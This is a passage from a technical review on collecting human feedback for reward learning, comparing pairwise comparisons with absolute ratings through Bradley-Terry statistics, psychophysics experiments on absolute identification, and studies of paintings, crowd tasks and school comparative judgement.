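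Under the Bradley-Terry model, one answer about an evenly split pair provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the score difference, and one answer about a pair that splits 95 to 5 provides 0.0475. It therefore takes about five answers about the lopsided pair to match one about the even pair. Estimating the score difference with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 100 answers for the even pair and 530 for the lopsided one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

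This is information about the size of the difference. If the designer only wants to know which clip is better, lopsided pairs need far fewer answers. A single answer about a 95-to-5 pair is right 95 percent of the time, while a majority vote on a 55-to-45 pair needs about 270 answers to be as reliable.

Nor does the formula mean that a designer should always pick pairs with an even split. A reward model estimates how much each feature of a clip matters, and Shen and colleagues show that the information about those weights also grows with the square of the difference in features. Two identical clips split evenly but reveal nothing. Suppose the reward depends only on speed, and each extra unit of speed adds 1 to the score:

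| Difference in speed | Split of answers | Information about the weight on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 to 48 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 73 to 27 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92 to 8 | 0.439 |
| 5.0 | 99.3 to 0.7 | 0.166 |

In this example, viewers heavily favour one clip in the best pair. When clips vary in several features, a designer can do better with two that differ greatly but are about equally good, such as a fast, clumsy run and a slow, graceful one. The answers then show how viewers trade speed against grace.

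Shen and colleagues tested eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets. Two methods that maximise total Fisher information, and so balance closely matched pairs against varied features, did better than choosing either the closest pairs or those with the widest predicted gaps. Another reward model judged the pairs, so the experiment can't show what happens when people find some of the selected pairs hard to judge.

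### Close pairs are harder for people

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot learning how fast a user would like it to move. It treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, so it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal, the selection method they criticise, even ranks a pair of identical trajectories as the best possible question.

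Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the user's preferences. For two identical clips, both uncertainties are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the possible users would certainly choose the left clip and the other half the right, the robot is still uncertain by 1 bit, but no uncertainty would remain if it knew the user's preferences, so the gain is 1 bit. The 2017 system's rule of picking pairs on which its reward models disagree is similar.

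Bıyık and colleagues tried both methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people watching a real robot. In each test, participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour produced by the reward learned from those questions. The samples were small, but unlike the test on language models, these tests included the difficulty people have in answering the questions.

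Information gain still relies on a model of how hard each question is. The Bradley-Terry model predicts more mistakes on close pairs, and *p*(1 − *p*) accounts for those mistakes, but not for viewers who become frustrated or settle a close call with an irrelevant cue. Suppose viewers' habit of favouring smooth movement is worth 0.3 on the reward scale. If the jerkier clip is really better by 0.2, most viewers will choose the smoother one. If it is better by 3, the habit only lowers its share of the votes from 95 to 94 percent. Choices between close pairs are also less repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between chatbot responses after three days. They picked the same response 74 percent of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59 percent if it had been slight.

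A reasonable compromise is to choose pairs of clips that differ visibly but have no obvious winner. How different the clips need to be depends on the viewers and the task, so a designer has to find out by testing.

### Items that people compare only once

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the use of the Bradley-Terry formula in chatbot rankings with its use in reward models for chatbots, where there are far fewer comparisons per item. One public chatbot ranking used over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each. In reward modelling, the items compared are individual responses, and each usually appears in only one comparison. A dataset of 100,000 responses then has 50,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response would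 take on the order of a million. There would also be no chain of comparisons connecting one pair of responses to another.

A reward model avoids these problems because it computes scores from features. Statisticians have used this approach, called Bradley-Terry regression, since the 1970s, for instance to predict the strength of a new sports team from its players.

Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, a neural network trained this way recovers the true differences in reward over most of the range of features. Their proof assumes that the features capture everything relevant to the reward, that the reward changes smoothly with them, that the annotators' errors follow the logistic pattern, and that training comes close to the best possible fit.

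The guarantee is weak when there are many features. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the prediction error shrinks as *n* to the power −*s*/(*s* + *d*), where *n* is the number of comparisons, *s* reflects how smooth the problem is and *d* is the number of features. If *s* is 4, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons with 10 features, and about 67 million times as many with 100. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so although the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, it can't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data developers have.

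The proof also changes the meaning of the noise. Each annotator has a fixed personal bias and would always give the same answer to the same question, so the randomness comes from drawing a different annotator each time. When the lower-reward behaviour wins a comparison, the result reflects disagreement between people, and the size of a reward difference depends on how widely they agree. The magnitudes could therefore still be recovered even if every annotator were perfectly consistent.

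Sun and colleagues reach two seemingly conflicting conclusions about which pairs to compare. The first is that pairs close in quality are better for estimating the size of the difference between two responses. A one-percentage-point error in the predicted preference shifts the estimated difference by 0.04 on an even pair but by 0.21 on a 95-to-5 pair. The second is that annotators label pairs more accurately when the gap in quality is wide. In one worked case, they label 67 percent of pairs correctly, and this rises to 78 percent if the responses vary twice as much in quality.

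They therefore suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. Such comparisons would also help determine the separate constant for each prompt. But the argument assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the gap in quality. People may find it much harder than the gap suggests to judge whether a poem is better as a poem than a tax answer is as a tax answer.

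### When an order is enough

Many uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. If a program generates 500 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, any scores in the right order will produce the same choice. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of their paper, Sun and colleagues argue that order is also enough for contextual bandits, problems in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward. As a simpler alternative to fitting a Bradley-Terry model, they propose training a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and using the predicted log-odds as its score. This method ignores the other response in the pair, so a mediocre response that beat a terrible one counts as a winner, but random pairing tends to even this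 out over many examples.

Knowing only the order of the rewards is not enough when the agent adds them up over several steps or averages them over uncertain outcomes, as in the gamble. The size of the rewards can also matter for language models, even though they usually receive only one per response. Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and how much drift is worthwhile depends on how much reward it brings. The same model must also answer every prompt, so improving its answer to one may worsen its answer to another.

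Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best available language model from error-free comparisons of responses to the same prompt. In their example, model A is better by 100 on one prompt, where it avoids a dangerous medical error, and model B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall. They also tracked 100 test prompts while training a model directly on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the prompts rose, so training was improving some prompts at the expense of others without information about which mattered more.

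The proof assumes error-free answers, but a viewer who follows the Bradley-Terry model would sometimes choose the worse option, and how often they did so would reveal how much better the other one was. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this frequency may not measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs split close to 100 to 0, so the model treats the two improvements as about equally important. They also point out that a single comparison can't reveal how often people would choose each response, though a reward model can estimate this from many similar pairs. The spelling example is the more serious objection because more data would not resolve it.

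One suggestion is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This is still a comparison, but the answer also shows how strong the preference is. Annotators took about 6 to 10 percent longer to give an amount than to pick a winner. If people can state these amounts consistently, designers no longer need to use mistakes and disagreements to infer how much a difference matters.

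## Laboratory studies of relative and absolute judgment

Statistical theory can describe what a designer would learn if people answered in a certain way, but only experiments can show whether people judge two items against each other more reliably than one item alone. Psychologists have studied a very simple version of this question for more than a century, using tones, lines and salty water.

### Naming one item at a time

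In an absolute identification experiment, the items differ in only one respect, such as the pitch of a tone, and are numbered in order. The participant hears one tone at a time, answers with a number, and is usually then told the correct one. In a discrimination experiment, the participant hears two tones and says, for example, which is higher.

Researchers often score identification in bits. A person who can always tell which of two equally likely tones has played transmits one bit per answer. Every doubling of the number of tones adds another bit, so perfect performance with eight tones scores three bits, and mistakes lower the score.

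Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together the early results. In an experiment by Pollack, listeners numbered tones that ranged from 100 to 8,000 hertz. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. A perfect score with 14 tones would have been 3.8 bits, but scores levelled off at about 2.5, which is equivalent to naming six tones without error. The limits for other qualities were similar, and they rose when items differed in several ways at once:

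| What people judged | Limit in bits | Items they could name without error |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | about 5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | about 10 |
| Pitch and loudness together | 3.1 | about 9 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | about 24 |
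| Six properties of a sound at once | 7.2 | about 150 |

For qualities that vary in one dimension, the average limit on absolute judgment was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. People with absolute pitch are an exception, since they can name 50 or 60 tones, and Miller said he could not explain why.

Pollack found that spreading the tones further apart barely improved the score, even when he changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20. Listeners who can name five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still make mistakes when a single series contains all ten. They can evidently hear the differences, so their difficulty seems to be turning what they hear into a number.

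A finer scale doesn't help either. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could choose only from the positions that occurred, and both groups transmitted about 3.25 bits. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the hunch that finer ones added little, and he thought Pollack's results supported this, at least for pitch.

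### The gap between naming and comparing

People can often tell two items apart easily as a pair but still confuse them when naming them one at a time. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, report that when people assign numbers to magnitudes, their estimates are roughly a hundred times as variable as their discriminations between the same stimuli near the threshold. The first of Miller's three main ways around the limit on absolute judgment was to make relative judgments instead, though he did not review the evidence on them in the article.

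This gap is the best laboratory support for asking people to compare. However, a single answer to "which is higher?" gives at most one bit of information, while identifying the pitch of one tone gives up to 2.5 bits, even though identifications are wrong more often. The advantage of comparisons comes from combining them. Each comparison with a well-chosen reference tone can halve the remaining possibilities, so four error-free comparisons would pick out one tone from 14, which Pollack's listeners could not do reliably by naming the tone.

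*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) describes the same trade-off in online tasks, where comparisons were less noisy than scores but usually less informative. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, with enough answers spread evenly over the items, the better method depends on how much less noisy the comparisons are. Laboratory results therefore favour comparisons only if the difference in noise is large.

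The two laboratory tasks also differ in the number of possible answers, because identification usually offers many and discrimination only two. When Lacouture and Marley used a set of just two items, people shown one item at a time named it almost perfectly. The same two items became much harder to name when they belonged to a larger set. Some of the difficulty of absolute judgment therefore comes from having many alternatives.

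Offering only two answers doesn't remove the problem, though. In an experiment by Stewart and Brown, people classified single tones of many pitches as low or high. They needed to remember only one boundary, yet they were highly accurate only when the preceding tone determined the answer. For example, if they had just learned that one tone was low and the next was lower, they knew that the next must be low too.

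### How earlier items affect the answer

Stewart and Brown's result is one of many in which the answer to one item depends on the items before it. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for strong sequence effects and failed to find them. The largest effect is assimilation, in which people answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it really is. A quiet tone that follows a loud one therefore gets too high a number. Items two or more places back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, called contrast, which gradually fades for items further back.

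Ward and Lockhead found assimilation even in an identification task without stimuli. Participants guessed a number and then saw the supposed correct answer, and their guesses still leaned towards the last answer shown.

One explanation is that people judge each item on its own and the previous item biases the result. If so, weakening its influence should make answers more accurate. Stewart and Chater tested this with eight levels of loudness, playing each sound at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy fell. This suggests that listeners were using the previous sound as a reference, which improved their accuracy even though it also biased their answers.

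### The relative judgment model

Stewart and colleagues built a model on this idea. It assumes that people do not use lasting memories of how loud or high each item is. Suppose there are ten evenly spaced tones, and the last three were numbers 9, 4 and 8. The model explains the answer to the 8 as follows:

1. The listener registers the difference between the current tone and the previous one, which is +4.
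2. Traces of earlier differences leak into this impression. The drop from 9 to 4 was a difference of −5. If a tenth of it leaks in, the listener's impression is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.
3. The listener adds the impression to the number just announced as correct, giving 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.
4. The listener converts this value into one of the available answers, with some random error. The tone was clearly higher than number 4, so only 5 to 10 remain possible. The error grows with the number of possible answers, so it is half as large again as it would be if the previous tone had been number 6, which leaves only four.

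If we ignore the random error and keep only the most recent leak, the first three steps reduce to

answer = Sₙ + α(Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ₋₂)

where Sₙ is the place of the current tone, Sₙ₋₁ and Sₙ₋₂ are the places of the two before it, and α is the share of the earlier difference that leaks in. In the example, this is 8 + 0.1 × (4 − 9) = 7.5. The previous tone has a plus sign, so it pulls the answer towards itself, while the tone before that has a minus sign and pushes the answer away. The leak therefore produces both assimilation and contrast.

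The fourth step explains why people can name only a limited number of items, because adding tones spreads the same error over more answers. It also helps explain why people name the highest and lowest tones more accurately than those in the middle. A tone at either end of the range leaves fewer possible answers on average, and people can miss it in only one direction.

To check that the model could explain all these effects at once, Stewart and colleagues gave 120 students sets of six, eight or ten tones, spaced 6 or 12 percent apart in frequency. Each student identified 840 tones by number and saw the correct number after each answer. Their answers transmitted between 1.26 and 1.52 bits of information on average, equivalent to naming two or three tones without error. Yet the students almost always knew whether the pitch had gone up or down, since only 1.2 percent of their responses were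 on the wrong side of the previous tone's number.

A person who rates clips of a robot is not told the correct rating after each one. In the model, people who get no feedback start from their own previous answer, so a mistake in one answer carries over into the next. In a simulation with ten tones, removing feedback cut the information that answers carried about the current tone from 1.23 to 0.73 bits and raised the information they carried about the previous answer from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. By this measure, an answer without feedback depended slightly more on the previous answer than on the current tone. These figures are predictions, but an experiment by Mori and Ward also found that people's previous answers influenced their current ones more when they got no feedback.

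### The case against the model

Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, found that the model wrongly predicts low accuracy after large jumps between stimuli. If tone 10 follows tone 1, for example, nine answers remain possible, so the model adds a great deal of error. The data did not show this low accuracy, and in Lacouture's experiment with lines, people were especially accurate after the largest jumps. They concluded that in matching the averages, the model gets details wrong.

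In a reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart found the same rise in accuracy in three more data sets and accepted that it was real. When fitted to individual answers instead of averages, the original model did predict a rise, but too small a one. Stewart then changed the model so that people sometimes compare an item with the one two places back, if that one is much closer in value. In the sequence 9, 1, 10, for example, a listener would compare the 10 with the 9. This improved the fit, although the model still underestimated accuracy after large jumps in two of the four data sets.

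The change also makes the theory less distinctive. Stewart acknowledged that if people could use any earlier item as a reference, the model would effectively include a long-term memory for magnitudes. It would then resemble the rival exemplar models, in which people remember each item with its number and look for the best match. People do seem to have some memory of this kind. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, people's answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering.

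Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the two accounts by asking people to carry out the proposed mental steps openly. In the first experiment, 22 students named eight lines, each 16 percent longer than the next shortest. They also did a matching task, in which they saw all eight lines around a target and had to find the one of equal length. The two tasks produced similar confusions, and performance in both was better near the ends of the range. Guest and colleagues took this as a sign that people name a line by matching it against remembered examples, but cautioned that the evidence was correlational.

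In the second experiment, 16 students saw the lines one at a time and reported how many steps separated each line from the previous one, from 0 to 7. Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. When the same line appeared twice in a row, only 35 percent of answers were correct, and on large jumps the students did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues then added each reported jump to the true position of the previous line to estimate how accurately someone could identify the lines from these judgments. The resulting identifications were far less accurate than real ones, and no more accurate for lines at the ends of the range than for the others.

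This is evidence against the relative judgment model, but it doesn't refute it. People may use differences that they can't report, as Guest and colleagues acknowledge. The feedback also told participants the size of the jump but not which line they had seen, whereas ordinary identification gives them a known starting point for the next answer. Guest and colleagues still find the poor results for repeated lines hard to reconcile with the model, and suspect that people use relative judgment on only a few trials, if any. By contrast, a leading hybrid model needed a relative component on 62.5 percent of trials to fit one set of data. Researchers still disagree about how people perform absolute identification, but both sides accept the capacity limit and the sequence effects.

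Participants in the 2016 paper had to remember a line that had disappeared and estimate the size of a difference, while a labeler choosing between two clips only has to give the direction of the difference. The paper is therefore not evidence that people are bad at choosing between two items, despite its title. Stewart's students got the direction wrong in 1.2 percent of responses, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest caution in asking labelers how much better one clip is, as some designers do to recover the magnitudes that a plain choice leaves out. Direct comparisons can also go wrong, since students made mistakes in the matching task even with all eight lines in view.

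### Examples, practice and the limit

How a designer might improve ratings depends on which mechanism is right. If the relative judgment model is right, a rating is already a comparison with whatever the person saw just before, but the designer did not choose that reference and the reward model does not account for it. Asking for a comparison makes the reference explicit. If people instead match items against remembered examples, showing them good examples and having them practise could make their ratings more accurate.

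Practice does help with some materials. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, had 12 people name 30 lines of different lengths over ten sessions. Their scores rose by about 0.8 bits with no sign of levelling off. Six other people judged the distance between two dots in a dark room, where they could not use the edges of the screen as a guide, and improved by 0.55 bits. Earlier studies, mostly with tones, found much less improvement. In one of them, which used only six items, performance improved by 8.5 percent over 12,000 trials, even with money as an incentive.

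Dodds and colleagues suggest that people improve when they start out fairly accurate and practise with a large set of items, which is possible for lengths but difficult for loudness. The limit is therefore less fixed than Miller's figures imply. But these participants received the correct answer after each mistake. A project can train labelers this way only on tasks with known right answers, which excludes the backflip.

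### Applying the results to agent behaviour

The tones in these experiments differ only in frequency, which the experimenter knows and can use to check every answer. A labeler comparing clips of a walking robot has to decide how good each one is overall, when the clips may vary in speed, posture, smoothness and risk.

Extra attributes make items easier to identify. In the study with 150 distinguishable categories, sounds varied in six properties, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each property separately. A person could probably recognise far more than six kinds of robot movement too. But the listeners never had to combine the properties into one overall judgment, so the experiment doesn't show how many levels of overall quality a person can distinguish. Miller also observed that people judge each attribute less accurately when they have to attend to several at once.

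Clips of behaviour are harder to compare than tones because one clip may be faster and the other safer, whereas one tone is simply higher than the other. The experiments on tones and lines don't show that people make such trade-offs more consistently when comparing pairs than when rating clips individually. Nor do they suggest that comparing clips would stop a labeler from favouring graceful leaps when the task is to run fast.

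Comparisons also depend on memory. Stewart and colleagues review evidence that memory for pitch fades rapidly, and that hearing a similar tone in the meantime makes it worse. If memory for movement behaves similarly, comparisons should work best when people can see both clips together or in quick succession. The laboratory results therefore support comparing two-second clips more strongly than comparing long written answers, because a reader may have forgotten much of the first answer by the end of the second.

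The capacity limit is also a weaker objection to ratings than it seems, because using a five-point scale perfectly requires only 2.3 bits, less than Miller's average of 2.6. If clips range from falling over to sprinting, five levels may be enough for the agent to learn what to improve. Comparisons are more useful when the clips differ in quality by less than one step of the scale.

The most useful lesson for reward learning is that ratings are likely to drift when people have no fixed reference. Studies of more complex judgments support this. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that judges on a television dance competition gave higher marks over 20 seasons, and that professors gave higher grades as they repeated a course. Better dancing and teaching could explain these increases, but ratings also rose when people rated short stories in random order over two weeks. The proposed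 explanation is that evaluating becomes easier with repetition, and people mistake this ease for quality in the thing they are rating.

Ratings can also drift downwards. *Later Is (Usually) Worse* (Bromley and Koch, 2022) reports three studies in which people described a series of other people, and their descriptions and evaluations became more negative as the series went on. Bromley and Koch's explanation is that people describe each person by what sets them apart from the earlier ones, and that these differences are more often faults than virtues. A designer therefore needs to measure drift in the project's own labelers before correcting for it.

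Drift is a particular problem in the usual training loop because later clips come from a later version of the agent. Suppose a labeler's marks rise by one point while the agent makes no real progress but develops a habit of dragging one leg. The recent clips get higher marks and also contain more leg-dragging, so the reward model may learn to reward leg-dragging. If the labeler compares an old clip with a new one in the same sitting, the labeler's increased leniency largely cancels out, although the order of the two clips can introduce its own bias. A designer who prefers ratings could mix old clips into each new batch and check whether their marks have changed.

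## Studies that collected ratings and comparisons of the same items

Having people both rate and compare the same complex items, such as paintings or essays, is a test closer to reward learning than having them name tones or lines. Comparisons usually do better in such studies, but they are often based on many more answers than the ratings, so it takes some care to tell whether the format or the number of answers made the difference.

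### Paintings that the same experts rated and compared

The most closely matched study is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists each judged 50 Chinese paintings from one category (flowers and birds, landscapes or figures). They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days of rest, they saw the paintings in pairs and picked a winner or a tie on each of the same five criteria. The resulting dataset, PPAINT, contains 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons of 150 paintings.

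To measure how well the experts agreed, Zhao and colleagues ranked the items for each expert, directly from the ratings and with an Elo calculation from the comparisons. They then computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, which corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

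Comparisons also produced a more stable group ranking than ratings did. When Zhao and colleagues split the five experts in a category into two halves, the halves' rankings correlated at 0.836 when the experts made comparisons and 0.757 when they gave ratings. Another test, closer to a measure of validity, used paintings that an expert discussion had sorted into high, medium and low quality. For three paintings, one from each tier, the rankings matched the order of the tiers 92 percent of the time with comparisons and 86 percent with ratings.

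For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so a mistake in one comparison affects the painting's rank much less than a mistake in its rating. With only five levels for 50 paintings, the ratings also produce many ties.

In the first of two checks, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a 4 beat a 3 and equal ratings counted as a tie, and measured agreement on the same 612 pairs per category in both formats. All five experts agreed on 42.4 percent of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7 percent when their ratings were converted. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. These figures are the most relevant for reward learning, where a clip may appear in only one comparison. They show a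 real but moderate advantage for a single comparison over the difference between two ratings.

The second check varied the number of experts. The ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, compared with 0.791 for one expert's ratings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparisons comes from the format itself.

Neither check takes into account how long each format took. The 15 experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings (roughly 28 minutes each) and about 108 hours on comparisons (roughly 7 hours each). Three experts' ratings, which took under an hour and a half altogether, had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. This was higher than the correlation between one expert's seven hours of comparisons and the full panel's comparisons. The two correlations are only roughly comparable because they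 use different standards, but a project with a fixed budget might do better to hire more raters.

The raters could consult reference paintings for each level of the scale, which should have made their ratings more uniform than those of unaided raters. But the experts made the comparisons second, after they had studied every painting, which may have given the comparisons an advantage too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have affected the results.

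### What only the ratings could supply

The experts used the five-point scale very differently from one another. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10 to 81 percent. Comparisons avoid this problem, but unlike the ratings, they can't show which category has the better work, because nobody compared a landscape with a figure painting. They also can't show whether the winner within a category is excellent or merely the best of a weak group.

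Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings on which the raters agreed closely as fixed points at levels 2, 3 and 4. They scored the comparisons by two methods, Elo and Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model. Without the fixed points, the two methods produced almost exactly the same order, but their scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Adding the fixed points reduced this difference to 0.16. Using comparisons for the order and ratings for the level also appears in the training of reward models, covered in a later section.

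### Crowd workers and questions with known answers

Shah and colleagues could check whether responses were correct, as well as whether workers agreed, because most of their seven tasks had factual answers. They gave each task to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs.

In theory, ratings should never do worse than comparisons. They seem to contain the same information and more, since anyone with two ratings can work out which is higher. Shah and colleagues tested this by converting ratings into comparisons and counting errors. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for these two tasks an "error" is a disagreement between workers.

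| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time for the task, comparisons | Median time for the task, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
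| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons had the lower error in every task. Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare two things by first putting a number on each. If they did, ratings converted into comparisons would have been about as accurate.

The advantage varies widely between tasks. It is largest for distances, where the workers' numerical estimates identified the longer of two distances barely more often than chance. A person may know that one pair of cities is further apart than another without knowing the mileage, and few people can name the frequency of a piano note. Those tasks required knowledge of a unit as well as a judgment. Rating a clip out of ten doesn't, so the tasks with taglines and search results are better guides. The gap was only 2 percentage points for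 taglines and 5 for search results.

Workers who compared items finished every task faster than workers who rated them, but a single comparison was not always quicker than a single rating. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses data from these experiments, imply that each item appeared in just one pair, so workers who compared gave half as many answers. On that basis, a comparison took about 10 seconds and a numerical answer 19 for distances, and 36 and 66 seconds for spelling. The two kinds of answer took about equally long for ages, piano notes and search results. For taglines, a comparison took longer, at about 50 seconds against 34 for a rating.

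### Weighing lower noise against less information

Shah and colleagues also worked out how the trade-off between noise and information affects the final scores. Suppose *n* ratings spread evenly over *d* items, and the random error in each rating has variance σ². The expected squared error in an item's estimated score is then

error = dσ² / n

The error for comparisons has the same form, except that the variance of the comparison noise replaces σ² and there is an extra factor that depends on how widely the items differ. Both errors therefore shrink at the same rate as the number of answers grows. If comparisons are the better choice for a large project of this kind, they are still better at twice the size.

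Their bounds on the extra factor are too loose to show where the threshold lies, but the threshold is easy to calculate for a large set of closely matched items under Thurstone's model. A judge could compare two items by privately rating each and reporting the higher one. This comparison would have twice the noise variance of a single rating, and the report would omit the size of the difference. The designer would then need about 57 percent more comparisons than ratings to estimate the scores equally well. Comparisons would break even with ratings if seeing the items side by side cut the variance of the comparison noise by about 36 percent. The calculation assumes a fine enough rating scale and equally strict raters. Differences in strictness would favour comparisons, while lopsided pairs would favour ratings.

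Shah and colleagues recommend running a pilot that collects a few answers of each kind to questions with known answers, estimating the noise in both, and choosing accordingly. They also tried the full procedure on three of their tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and estimating scores from their answers. For distances, where comparisons had been far more accurate, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. It was 0.444 and 0.508 for piano notes, and a nearly equal 0.358 and 0.350 for spelling mistakes. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, even though the workers making them had given fewer answers.

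A task like the backflip has no known answers, so the closest substitute would be a related task with a measurable score, such as running speed. The result might not carry over to the original task.

### Judging people at work

Psychologists who study job performance have asked whether absolute or comparative ratings better predict an outside measure. In *Is It All Relative?* (2011), Goffin and Olson reviewed research on ratings of employees, of other people's traits and of people's own attitudes. They found evidence that comparative ratings were more valid, although researchers in these fields had used absolute ratings almost exclusively. Their explanation, which is partly evolutionary, is that people may often be able to judge others more accurately by comparing them.

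This is some of the best evidence that the benefit can extend beyond agreement. But "comparative" is broader here, covering any judgment of a person against other individuals or groups, while an absolute rating uses a scale that doesn't explicitly mention other people. A manager who rates an employee relative to the rest of the department is making a comparative rating, even though the result is a number for one person. The review therefore supports giving raters an explicit reference group at least as much as it supports asking them which of two items is better. For clips of an agent, that could mean a scale whose midpoint is the typical behaviour of last week's version.

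### Comparative judgement in schools

In education, the method is called comparative judgement. Teachers or examiners say which of two pieces of student work is better, and the Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into scores. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, quote Christodoulou, an advocate of the method, as saying that "humans are very bad at making such absolute judgements". Designers of reward learning make the same psychological claim.

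*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early trial in which 28 judges assessed 357 design portfolios, each the product of seven hours' work. Their 3,416 comparisons covered less than 6 percent of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

That number is the scale separation reliability, the share of the variation in the scores that does not come from uncertainty in estimating them:

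reliability = 1 − (average uncertainty / spread of scores)²

In the portfolio trial, the spread was about 4.45 times the uncertainty, which gives 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. Nobody had to judge the same work twice to obtain this figure. The uncertainty comes from the fitted model, so the figure can be trusted only as far as the model can.

Reliability also depends on which items the judges see. If the portfolios had been more alike, with a spread of 1 unit instead of about 3 and the same uncertainty of 0.67, the reliability would have been 0.55. *Comparative judgement in education research* states that more varied work leads to more reliable outcomes. High reliability for clips that range from falling over to sprinting therefore wouldn't show that people can rank ten good sprints.

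### How adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

The portfolio trial used adaptive pairing. After four rounds run like a chess tournament, the program mostly paired portfolios with similar scores, aiming for odds of about 2 to 1, so that each answer would give more information. But in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

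Suppose the judges toss a coin for every pair. After four rounds, about one essay in 16 has won every time by luck. The program now pairs it mainly with other lucky essays. It wins about half of these comparisons, and because its opponents also have high scores, the model keeps its score high. It seldom meets the unlucky essays, which would beat it half the time and show that they were no worse. The scores spread out, and the formula counts this spread as real variation in quality.

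Something similar happened with real essays. Benton and Gallacher describe a study by Bramley and Vitello in which two groups of experienced examiners compared the same 150 English essays. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs, yet the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the students' other English results. Kimbell describes another case in which two panels judged the same International Baccalaureate essays with adaptive pairing. Each panel had a reliability of 0.95, but the correlation between their scores was only 0.64. If 0.95 had been accurate, the correlation should have been close to 0.95.

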